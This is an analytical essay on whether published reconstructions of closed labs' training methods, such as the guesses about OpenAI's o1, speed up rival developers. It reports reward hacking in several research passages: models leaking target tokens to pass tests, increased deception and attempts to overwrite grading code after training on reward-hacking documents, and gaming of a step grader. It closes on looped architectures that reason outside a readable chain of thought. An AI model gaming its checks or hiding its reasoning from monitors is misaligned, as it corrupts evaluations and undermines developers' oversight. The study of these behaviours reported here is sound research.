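The effect has to be estimated separately for each developer who reads the description, because months gained by a frontier developer do different harm from months gained by a follower. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered the effects of developers freely publishing their code, algorithms and scientific insights. He expected a bit more openness to have only a modest influence on the overall speed of AI development. He worried more that openness would make competition closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers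 differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them will be near the front at the end of the race.

A narrow lead leaves the leading developer little time to pause. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that needs six months of work after the rest of the system is finished. If a reconstruction has cut the developer's lead from twelve months to six, as in the earlier example, that work uses up the whole lead. Some safety measures also make a system less capable. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and a developer with a rival close behind might not accept that handicap.

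Bostrom also gives reasons to expect a smaller effect. Copying and implementing an idea takes time, so its originator keeps an advantage for a while after publishing it. Companies may invest less in research if they can't keep the results to themselves, which would slow progress, though he found the evidence on this inconclusive. And if the most dangerous systems are still far off, whatever developers release today would have spread anyway by the time it matters. Nine years of progress since he wrote have weakened that last reason. However, Bostrom was discussing developers who publish everything, and a reconstruction gives followers much less information.

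### When the readers are AI agents

An AI agent that searches the literature and runs its own tests would change several terms of the formula. It could find an obscure post that no expert had read and test the claim instead of relying on the author's reputation, so even Byrnes's random person might be taken seriously. That raises the chance that a hint is used, but faster testing also makes the hint less valuable. If each test in the earlier example took three days instead of a month, ruling out ten directions would save about two weeks instead of five months.

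Two experiments give some idea of what agents can do. Both use the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether agents could turn a description into a working improvement. In each of 19 tasks, the agent received the program behind one record and tried to match the next. It could also receive hints about what the new record-holder had changed, in the form of pseudocode (an outline of a program), a plain description or a miniature research paper. The score was the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

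$$\text{FSR} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

If the record had fallen from ten minutes to eight, an agent that reached nine would score 50%. The agents struggled even with detailed hints. They ran on models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result now mainly shows that a correct description still leaves work to do.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) let newer models propose their own ideas. Their system turned each idea into changes to a training program, ran the program, and fed the results into the next round of proposals. On the speedrun task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus got more than 90% of their ideas to run. Over ten rounds of eighty ideas each, Opus found a method that cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. On a second task, teaching a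 small model mathematics, the system raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from a Stanford graduate class given the same assignment.

The best human time on the speedrun was 2.1 minutes, about nine times faster than the system's. The contestants' code was public, but the models worked from a much slower starting program and the results of their own experiments. The gap suggests how much a good description could help an agent able to carry it out, and shows that easy testing had not made descriptions redundant. Most of the models stopped improving early in the search, and only Opus kept finding better methods.

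Stronger models have since replaced the ones used in both experiments, and today's agents would probably do better. The computing needed to test ideas is a harder limit to overcome. In the search, each speedrun idea took 25 minutes of training on a network of 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Some discoveries carry over to larger models. Zhao and colleagues mention Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that came out of the speedrun and later helped developers train much bigger networks. But when a technique shows its benefit only at full scale, an agent needs a lot of computing to test it, so a credible report that a leading lab has made it work keeps most of its value.

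Automated tests also need safeguards against models exploiting them. Several times while Si and colleagues were building their system, the models changed the network so that it had access to information from the tokens it was supposed to predict. These changes could have scored very well despite being worthless, so the researchers rewrote the final check to prevent such leaks.

### Models that read about their own training

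Researchers use the term reward hacking for this kind of cheating, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Reward hacking is also part of a separate concern about publication, unrelated to speeding up other developers. Developers train models on web text, so a future model may learn from a published reconstruction how its own developer trains and tests it, and behave differently as a result.

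The closest experiments to this question used documents about reward hacking and AI misbehaviour, not reconstructions. In January 2025, Anthropic published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a research note by Hu, Wright and colleagues. They generated two large sets of artificial documents, one describing a Claude that always hacks its rewards and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. After further training on the first set, the largest model in one series hacked its rewards in 9.1% of responses, up from 4.7%. Training on the second set lowered the rate to 3.5%. The second-largest model in the series showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why.

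The most harmful effects included deception and attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's work. Realistic training afterwards removed almost all of the increase in these behaviors, though some milder effects remained. Hu and colleagues saw no immediate safety concern for the models of the time, because their method made the claims far more prominent than they would be in ordinary training data.

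*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. Extra documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while documents about well-behaved AI cut its rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

In the work of Hu and colleagues, the documents that described hacking also stated that Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks are vulnerable to it, a conclusion that an outside analyst's reconstruction might also contain. But the researchers mixed this statement with several others about Claude's motives, so its effect on its own is unknown. The training also used far more text than a single reconstruction would supply. Most of the change in behaviour appeared within about 59 million tokens, equivalent to more than four thousand articles of 10,000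 words each.

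## Whether independent labs would reach the same ideas anyway

People who defend publishing a reconstruction usually say that other labs would soon have found the method anyway. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Publishing a method speeds up AI only if some lab gets the idea earlier than it otherwise would have.
2. Every lab that could use the idea already has it or will soon find it independently.
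3. Therefore, publishing the method speeds up AI very little.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 2, which people often defend with evidence for a weaker claim. "The labs already know", "some lab will soon know" and "every relevant lab will soon know" are different claims. If all the labs with the compute and skill to use a method already know it, they learn nothing from its publication. If some lab will soon find it, publication can't bring forward the method's first use by much, but it may still save the other labs a long search. Unless every relevant lab will soon have the method anyway, publication could narrow the gap between leaders and followers.

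An accurate reconstruction describes a method that at least one lab already uses. To defend publishing it on the grounds that other labs would reach the same ideas anyway, its writer has to show that labs that are behind would soon have found the method themselves.

### Simultaneous discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked out calculus independently in the seventeenth century. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier all have a claim to discovering oxygen. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Ogburn (1923), in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, argued that inventions come faster as the stock of knowledge grows, like compound interest. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several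 people is the normal pattern in science. He thought other researchers had been close to making many of the discoveries credited to one person, but gave up when they read that someone had beaten them.

AI labs know many of the same things because they read the same papers, recruit from the same universities and hire each other's staff. When everything needed to develop an idea is public, several labs may well be close to it.

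A list of ideas that people found independently doesn't show how many ideas only one person found, or how many useful ones everybody missed. Merton also counted cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeated a discovery made years earlier, and a lab that finds an idea years late has still fallen behind. Even the famous cases mostly support the claim that somebody will find an idea, not that each lab would find it independently. Newton and Leibniz both discovered calculus, but most other mathematicians learned it from them or their readers.

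### Five labs and one idea

A simple model shows how far apart "some lab" and "every lab" can be. Suppose that five labs are looking for the same idea. They work independently, each has a constant chance of finding it in any month, and each needs 20 months on average. The chance that none of them has found it after $t$ months is

$$P(\text{no lab has it}) = \left(e^{-t/20}\right)^5 = e^{-t/4}$$

so the first lab finds it after $20/5 = 4$ months on average. Any given lab still takes 20. The average time until all five have it is

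$$20\left(\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2} + 1\right) \approx 45.7 \text{ months}$$

After a year, there is a 95% chance that at least one lab has the idea but only a 2% chance that all five do.

If a lab's chance of finding an idea is the same every month, the time it has already spent searching doesn't shorten its expected wait. A lab that has found nothing by month four can still expect to search for another 20 months. If someone publishes the idea then, each lab still searching saves 20 months on average, even though another lab has already found it independently.

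In practice, rivals' chance of success probably rises over time, because public knowledge grows and the leader's product shows that there is something to find. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls the product's influence a "four minute mile" effect. If this effect cuts the rivals' remaining search from 20 months to five, a reconstruction can save them at most five months.

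Testing ideas also takes compute, and some labs have much more of it than others. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, developed many of the most important innovations, including modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models. A follower with little compute may therefore need much longer than the leaders to find an idea by itself, though the shortage can also lead it to look for efficient methods that richer labs neglect.

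### Shared blind spots

The labs in the model search independently, but real labs can share a mistake. Suppose that all five hold the same false assumption, which rules out the idea. They drop it at the same moment, after 15 months on average, and each then searches independently for another five. A single lab still needs 20 months on average, but the first discovery now comes after

$$15 + \frac{5}{5} = 16 \text{ months}$$

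| Average time until | Independent labs | Labs with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| A given lab has the idea | 20 months | 20 months |
| The first lab has the idea | 4 months | 16 months |
| All five labs have the idea | 45.7 months | 26.4 months |

The blind spot removes most of the benefit of having five labs instead of one. The labs also finish closer together because they all start looking in the right place at the same time. An outsider who exposes the false assumption at the beginning saves every lab 15 months on average and brings the first discovery forward by the same amount, so publication speeds up the frontier as well as the followers.

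A reconstruction usually comes after one lab has already dropped a wrong assumption that the labs shared. It can still help the others drop it, especially if they can tell from the finished product that something worked but not which of their assumptions was wrong.

### Speculating about the limits of language models

On LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about advanced AI post, one contributor asked how freely outsiders should speculate about what language models can't do. Safety researchers and researchers trying to make the models more capable both want to know whether a model could ever perform a given task, why it fails now, and whether a known technique would fix the failure. For safety researchers, the answers affect how soon they expect danger and which safety methods they think are worth pursuing.

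The contributor sketched an extreme case for speculating freely. On this view, the labs employ world-class researchers, have unpublished results well ahead of the public literature, and have either tested anything an outsider could think of or put a team on it. The outsider is also probably wrong, and probably nobody will read the post.

The contributor then gave several replies, and the most convincing is about researchers' limited attention. A lab can know about an idea and still do nothing with it. Its researchers have all heard that language models need long-term memory, for example, but they have heard dozens of similar claims and can pursue only a few. A good post might nudge one of them towards the right claim, and enough nudges could change what a lab works on. So publishing an idea that labs already know may still be unsafe if they don't yet take it seriously enough to devote compute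 to it.

Groupthink adds to the problem. People who work together come to agree on which research is promising or prestigious, specialists can get tunnel vision, and whole fields follow fashions. These habits could produce the kind of shared blind spot in the model, and an outsider may not have them. Labs know about the danger and some try to correct for it, so a large lab won't necessarily miss any particular idea.

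The excuse that a post is probably wrong, or that nobody will read it, is odder than it looks. If the writer really expects that, there is little reason to post. The post is useful mainly if it is right and people act on it, which is also when it could do harm. Suppose that the chance of this is $p$, and that the post would then do $B$ of good and $H$ of harm. Its expected value is

$$pB - pH = p(B - H)$$

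Posting is better than staying silent if $B$ is larger than $H$. A small $p$ doesn't change that, but it makes the decision less important. The formula leaves out the chance that somebody may correct a doubtful idea, which is a legitimate reason to post it.

Writers also misjudge how many people will read their work. The contributor had expected hardly anyone to read an earlier post on the limits of language models, but it received about 400 points from readers' votes.

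Another reply is weaker. People who oppose faster AI development think the labs are making a mistake, so they must believe they understand something about AI that the labs don't. The contributor reasoned that if they are right, they should also expect to have some better ideas about making AI more capable. But someone can understand why a powerful system would be hard to control without knowing anything useful about how to train one. The labs can also test their ideas at a scale that few outsiders can afford.

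The contributor was sure that nobody should publish a detailed blueprint for advanced AI just to win an argument, but did not know where to draw the line for anything less. Even the claim that language models will never reach general intelligence could be hazardous if it is true and persuasive, because labs might stop spending money on a dead end.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best measurements of how quickly followers catch up compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025.

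The test favors the open-weight models. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they instead required it to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is above GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 but below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 from November, so by the stricter standard Kimi was at least five months behind.

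Other comparisons give longer gaps. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026.

The average gap of a few months shows how soon at least one open-weight developer catches up, because each day's figure uses only the best open-weight model. The other developers are further behind, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that followers in general soon learn what the leaders know. In the five-lab model, this would be like timing only the fastest follower.

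The index also measures what models can do, and a developer can match a closed model's score by a different method or by training on its outputs. Matching benchmark scores don't always mean equal ability, either. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger than four months, both for this reason and because closed labs don't always release their strongest models. Even so, in the SemiAnalysis report *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge two of the best open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

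A lag of this kind measures how long an open-weight model took to match an earlier closed model. In a June snapshot in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not show when an open-weight model would catch up to it.

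Training takes up part of the lag between a closed model's release and a follower matching it. Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that a follower that instantly understood a new method would still need three months to train a model with it. A follower that caught up in four months would then have had only one month to work out the method, which suggests that it was already working on the idea or reached the same performance some other way. But the lag is measured from the closed model's release, and its developer had used the method for some time before that.

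### Other ways that methods spread

Labs can learn about each other's methods through gossip and by hiring each other's researchers. Epoch AI mentions moves in both directions between OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. A new employee who has worked on a method can answer questions that no outside analyst could, such as which versions failed. A published reconstruction adds less for a lab that is trying to catch up and can hire such people.

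Academics have also rebuilt a closed system from an outline. Before DeepMind published its paper on AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team knew some high-level features of the architecture but not its details or the training innovations. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much computation.

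RoseTTAFold supports both sides. The academics filled in most of the missing detail themselves, which suggests that secrecy delays other labs only briefly. But they started from an outline that DeepMind had made public, the kind of outline a reconstruction tries to supply, so the case can't show how long they would have taken without one.

Open-weight developers publish much more about their methods than closed labs do. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model R1, has published technical reports on its methods, including a way to reduce the memory a model needs to generate text and a reinforcement learning algorithm that requires less compute than earlier ones. Readers can check these reports against the model itself. A reconstruction that arrives at a technique already in one of them reveals little beyond the fact that a leading lab relies on it.

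Downloadable models also spread progress. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats an explanation its writer heard for the speed of Chinese labs: DeepSeek supplies a base model near the frontier, and other labs close the remaining gap with further training. If this hearsay is right, those labs can keep up without rediscovering how to pretrain a model of that quality.

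The leading labs benefit from openness too, since they still follow the academic literature and can copy a technique from an open-weight developer as easily as a follower can. This is one reason Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas would make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They should need fewer experiments if they could simply copy the leaders' methods, so the claim that every relevant lab already knows how to train a frontier model is hard to believe.

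Followers can also use distillation. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At a guess of 10,000 tokens each, that comes to

$$10^7 \times 10^4 = 10^{11} \text{ tokens}$$

or 100 billion. For comparison, DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%. One with 1.5 billion managed only 28.9%, so there is a limit to how much a small model can absorb.

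Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar performance with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. That would make distillation more useful than most reconstructions to a developer trying to catch up. But a developer can't distil a model it has no access to, and the strongest closed models are sometimes available only to selected customers. The developer probably also needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task. A reconstruction could help with that, because a model's answers don't show which tasks and rewards were used to train it.

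### Short delays and labs that read the same accounts

Even if every relevant lab would soon find a method on its own, the time saved by a published reconstruction may still matter. If it saves the best open-weight developer two months, that is half of the average four-month lag, and the leader may need that time for safety work.

Small time savings can also add up. If ten methods build on one another and publication brings each forward by a month, the last arrives ten months early. But if labs could have developed all ten at the same time, the total saving may be no more than a month. A writer who considers only one publication can't tell which case applies.

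When several labs adopt a technique after a reconstruction of it is published, their agreement doesn't show that they would have found it anyway. If a popular reconstruction appears in March and four labs use the technique by December, all four may have got it from the reconstruction. Better evidence would come from before March, such as dated experiments or a paper that one of the labs had already submitted. The same problem applies to the several labs that released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, because they had all seen o1 and read the same speculation about it.

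Reading the same reconstruction can also make labs worse at discovery. If five labs each choose a different direction, one may succeed even when the others are wrong, but they lose that protection if they all follow the same reconstruction.

The existence of other routes makes any single publication look less important than publications are as a group. Suppose that a follower has five independent ways to learn a method within a year, each with a 30% chance of working. One is a public reconstruction, and the other four are equally popular articles by other analysts. The follower's chance of learning the method is

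$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

If one writer withholds an account, the chance falls only to $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$. Each of the five writers can therefore truthfully say they made little difference, but if all five had stayed silent, the follower would have had to find the method by itself.

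## What happened after OpenAI released o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers. Outsiders immediately began guessing how it worked, while other developers tried to match it. Just over four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which was about as good as o1 at competition mathematics, and explained how it had trained the model. Outsiders' guesses about a closed model can rarely be compared so directly with a method shown to work.

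### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI revealed what kind of training o1 had received but very little about how to carry it out. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI named reinforcement learning as the main technique. OpenAI also published two graphs showing that o1 improved steadily as more compute was used, either for reinforcement learning or for letting the model think longer, but it left the numbers off the compute axes.

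OpenAI published eight examples of o1's reasoning but hid the chain of thought from ordinary users. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) complained in *O1 Replication Journey* that the implementation, training data and even the model's complete outputs were secret.

A competitor could still learn from the announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked in a large model, and that more of it kept helping. OpenAI did not say which tasks it had used, what earned reward, or whether o1 ran a search algorithm while thinking.

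### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

Qin and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University documented their attempt to replicate o1 as they worked. Their first report covers the work up to 8 October 2024. In November, DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model called R1-Lite. The Shanghai team's second report (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) covers the period up to 22 November, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview. It already lists DeepSeek and Moonshot's assistant, Kimi, among several claimed replications.

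In December 2024, Zeng and colleagues published their "roadmap" for reproducing o1, and on December 20 OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 and Moonshot published Kimi k1.5, each with a technical report.

### What the reconstructions proposed

Qin and colleagues started from OpenAI's eight examples. They counted tokens, lines and keywords, and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to review the reasoning. Harder problems had longer chains of thought, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked where the model reconsidered. The team thought this looked like a tree search, in which each branch is a line of reasoning and the model backs out of the bad ones.

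The team concluded that they needed a tree-search algorithm and a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution so that the search can backtrack from bad ones. They joined the explored branches, including mistakes, into long worked examples and trained a model on those. With only 327 examples, this "journey learning" beat conventional training by more than 8% on a mathematics benchmark. The team called it the most crucial component of o1 they had decoded. Later in the same report, however, they described their explanation of o1's long reasoning as a hypothesis they lacked the evidence to verify. The benchmark result suggests that such examples help a small model, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI used them.

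Zeng and colleagues divided o1's probable method into four parts:

- policy initialization, which gives the model basic language ability and human-like habits such as checking its own work;
- reward design, which decides what counts as success and, where possible, turns one reward at the end into rewards for the steps along the way;
- search, which finds better solutions both during training and when the model answers a user;
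- learning, which improves the model with the data that search produces.

The researchers were right to put reinforcement learning at the centre, though OpenAI had already said that o1 used it. They included search by analogy with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, where search had worked. Search also keeps improving with more compute, as o1 seemed to do. Their framework was broad enough to cover rewarding only complete solutions. This breadth makes it hard to refute, but a developer who followed it would still have had to find out which parts mattered.

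Some outsiders thought o1's training might have been simpler. In a talk that November, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter set out four candidate explanations. One was that OpenAI sampled many solutions, checked their answers and trained the model on the correct solutions.

### What DeepSeek reported

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method close to that simple candidate. The researchers began with R1-Zero, an experimental model that they trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. A program checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning in the right place, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.

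For each question, the model made a group of $G$ attempts. The training algorithm compared the reward for each attempt, $r_i$, with the rewards for the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four of sixteen attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. The score applies to the whole attempt, so nobody has to judge the individual steps.

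R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. Qin and colleagues had taken that word as a sign of something like tree search, but R1-Zero produced it without any, so the word's presence in a model's output doesn't show that such a search was used.

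DeepSeek had also tried the more elaborate methods, and explained why it dropped them. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right. When they used a model to judge the steps, the model in training learned to exploit it. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in far more ways than a game of chess. Limiting the branches could trap the model in a mediocre solution. The search also depended on a second model to estimate how promising each partial answer was, and that model was hard to train.

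| | Qin and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | DeepSeek's R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model learns to reconsider | From examples built out of a search tree | From prompts or examples, then reinforcement learning | From reinforcement learning alone |
| What the reward measures | Each step | The result, with rewards for steps where possible | The final answer and its format |
| Role of tree search | Builds the training examples | Produces training data and improves answers | None |

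Guo and colleagues warn that their failures with search and step rewards do not prove that these methods cannot work. Step rewards did help them rank finished answers. R1 matched o1's results (79.8% against 79.2% on the 2024 AIME), but this does not show that OpenAI used the same method. The reconstructions were wrong about what a developer needed to match o1, and may also have been wrong about what OpenAI did.

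The simple method also depended on a strong starting model. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, but larger models improved substantially. Qin and colleagues experimented with models of 7 billion parameters, and a university team that tried the simple method at that size might well have given up on it.

R1-Zero was not a good product either. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and scored only 12.2% on a test of editing code. To produce R1, DeepSeek needed several more stages of training, including training on worked examples and rewards for helpfulness. R1 scored 53.3% on the same test.

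### Guesses about o3

When OpenAI announced o3, commenters on LessWrong tried to work out what had changed. One guessed that o3 generated many chains of thought, or a branching tree of them, and used a learned rule to pick the best. Another thought that, given its high running costs, o3 probably made many parallel attempts, possibly with tree search. He thought it less likely that o3 was mostly o1 with more reinforcement learning.

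An OpenAI employee wrote that o1 was "'just' an LLM trained with RL", as OpenAI had explained in September, and that o3 came from scaling up the reinforcement learning further. OpenAI's explanation was the most useful clue to how o1 was trained, and it had been public for three months, but many readers assumed that the method had to involve more than that.

The running costs did not require tree search either. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize, which runs a test of visual puzzles, let o3 make either 6 or 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. Commenters worked out that an attempt used about 55,000 tokens, at $60 per million:

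$$55{,}000 \times \frac{\$60}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$3.30$$

Six attempts would then cost about $20, and 1,024 attempts would cost about $3,400, which is roughly what people were quoting. Separate attempts are enough to explain these costs, but the costs don't show how o3 chose among the attempts. OpenAI later disclosed that in programming contests o3 ranked its candidate answers with a learned scoring function. The first commenter was therefore partly right about how o3 answered questions, even if not about how OpenAI trained it.

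Guesses like these also misled people who worked on safety. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* suggested that OpenAI might use a "controller" to steer o1 between branches of reasoning. Its author expected reinforcement learning on chains of thought to reward good reasoning as well as good results, which he considered safer. After a reader objected, he withdrew the claim and concluded that more such training would be bad for safety. DeepSeek's method rewards only the result and its format, which he had hoped labs would avoid.

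The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a better guess in the comments on that essay. Gwern argued that o1's main use was to produce training data for its successors, because OpenAI could take a successful solution, cut out the dead ends and train the next model on it. DeepSeek did something similar when training R1. It collected about 600,000 correct pieces of reasoning from an intermediate version, filtered out the unreadable ones and trained the next version on the rest. Whether OpenAI did the same is unknown.

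### Whether the reconstructions helped anyone catch up

Given the dates, DeepSeek is unlikely to have gotten its method from the public reconstructions. Its researchers had published the reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, and R1-Lite came out before Zeng and colleagues' roadmap. The first report from Shanghai preceded R1-Lite by about six weeks, but it recommended the tree search and step rewards that DeepSeek abandoned, so following it would probably have slowed a lab down.

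DeepSeek spent time on both search and step rewards, though not necessarily because of a reconstruction. Guo and colleagues say AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero inspired their search experiments, and they cite work on step rewards from as early as 2022.

If anything published about o1 sped up DeepSeek, it was more likely OpenAI's own announcement, which showed that the approach was worth paying for. By then, DeepSeek had had its algorithm for months without releasing a comparable model. But R1 also needed a strong starting model, V3, which DeepSeek didn't release until December 2024, so R1 might have appeared at about the same time without o1.

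Kimi k1.5 supports the idea that labs converge on similar methods. Moonshot reported that it, too, had managed without tree search or process reward models, so two companies published much the same simple approach in the same month. However, both had seen o1, and ideas could have passed between them through gossip or new employees. Their success fits the claim that some labs will soon find a method, but because both were among the strongest labs following OpenAI, it is little evidence that other labs will.

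Nobody outside these companies knows who read which reconstruction. A citation would show that a researcher had read one, but neither a citation nor its absence would show whether it had saved any time. Dated experiment records could show when each lab started and what it changed after September 2024, and interviews like those Cottier conducted about GPT-3 might also help.

DeepSeek's report probably saved other developers more time than all the guesses about o1. It described a method that readers knew had worked, and the model's weights could be downloaded. It also described DeepSeek's failed attempts. Researchers rarely publish these, as Millidge complained. Guo and colleagues mention several 2025 projects that the report inspired.

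### The dispute over distillation

Another possible explanation for DeepSeek's speed is that it distilled OpenAI's models. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of this, but it gave no details.

The Shanghai team had already shown that distilling o1 was feasible, even though OpenAI hid the chain of thought. Huang and colleagues prompted o1 to write out long solutions and trained a 72-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of these solutions. The model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini, a smaller model in the same series. The one-problem lead over o1-preview could easily be luck, so it is fairer to call the two models equal on this test. The team wrote that distillation was widespread among the claimed replications and often undisclosed. They declined to disclose their own distillation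 in full, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

DeepSeek answered the charge in a revised version of its report. According to Guo and colleagues, V3, the starting model for R1, was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. The researchers say they did not intentionally add OpenAI's outputs during the final phase of pretraining. They also say DeepSeek's own models and human annotators produced R1's later training examples. Reviewers received the data from the later stages, but other readers could not use the revised report to check that data because it has only a placeholder where the public address should be.

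DeepSeek also tested its method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from August 2024 that cannot have been trained on o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary instruction training. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on copying o1. But 22.3% is far below the 77.9% scored by R1-Zero, a larger model, so the test cannot rule out that text from OpenAI's models contributed to R1-Zero's success.

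It is unclear from the report whether DeepSeek ran this experiment before o1 came out or only used a model from before then. At least some of the testing happened after o1's release, because it included the 2025 AIME. If DeepSeek did the training before September 2024, it had already begun the work that led to R1 when OpenAI announced o1.

In another DeepSeek experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters by large-scale reinforcement learning. It scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, well below the 72.6% scored by a model of the same size distilled from R1. At that size, access to R1's answers would help a follower more than knowing DeepSeek's method and having the compute to apply it.

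## What safety work gains from open analysis of training methods

Rival developers want to know how labs train closed models, and so do researchers who test models for danger, officials who write rules for them, and forecasters who estimate when new capabilities will arrive.

Knowing how a model was trained helps testers predict its failures. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever earns reward, so a tester who knows what a lab rewards can guess how the model might cheat. If a program checks only the final answer, the model may learn to pass the check without solving the problem. If a second model grades each step, the first may learn to write steps that get high grades without being sound, as happened when DeepSeek tried this method.

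Forecasters want to know whether a lab can repeat an improvement. OpenAI's o3 came from scaling up the reinforcement learning behind o1, which suggested that more compute would bring further gains. If the improvement had come from a one-off efficiency gain instead, forecasters would have had reason to expect less further progress.

Outsiders also need to know something about how a model was trained to judge whether the tools for overseeing it still work and to check its developer's safety claims. Both needs came up when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

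### What outsiders know about Astra's architecture

About two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported, based on leaked inside information, that Astra uses recurrent depth, which would make it at least partly a looped transformer. Gomez had guessed in OpenMythos, with much less evidence, that Claude Mythos uses recurrent depth too.

The report alarmed safety researchers because they often catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, and a looped network can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as writing that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a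 written chain of thought for long reasoning, all else being equal, until other ways of inspecting a model work just as well.

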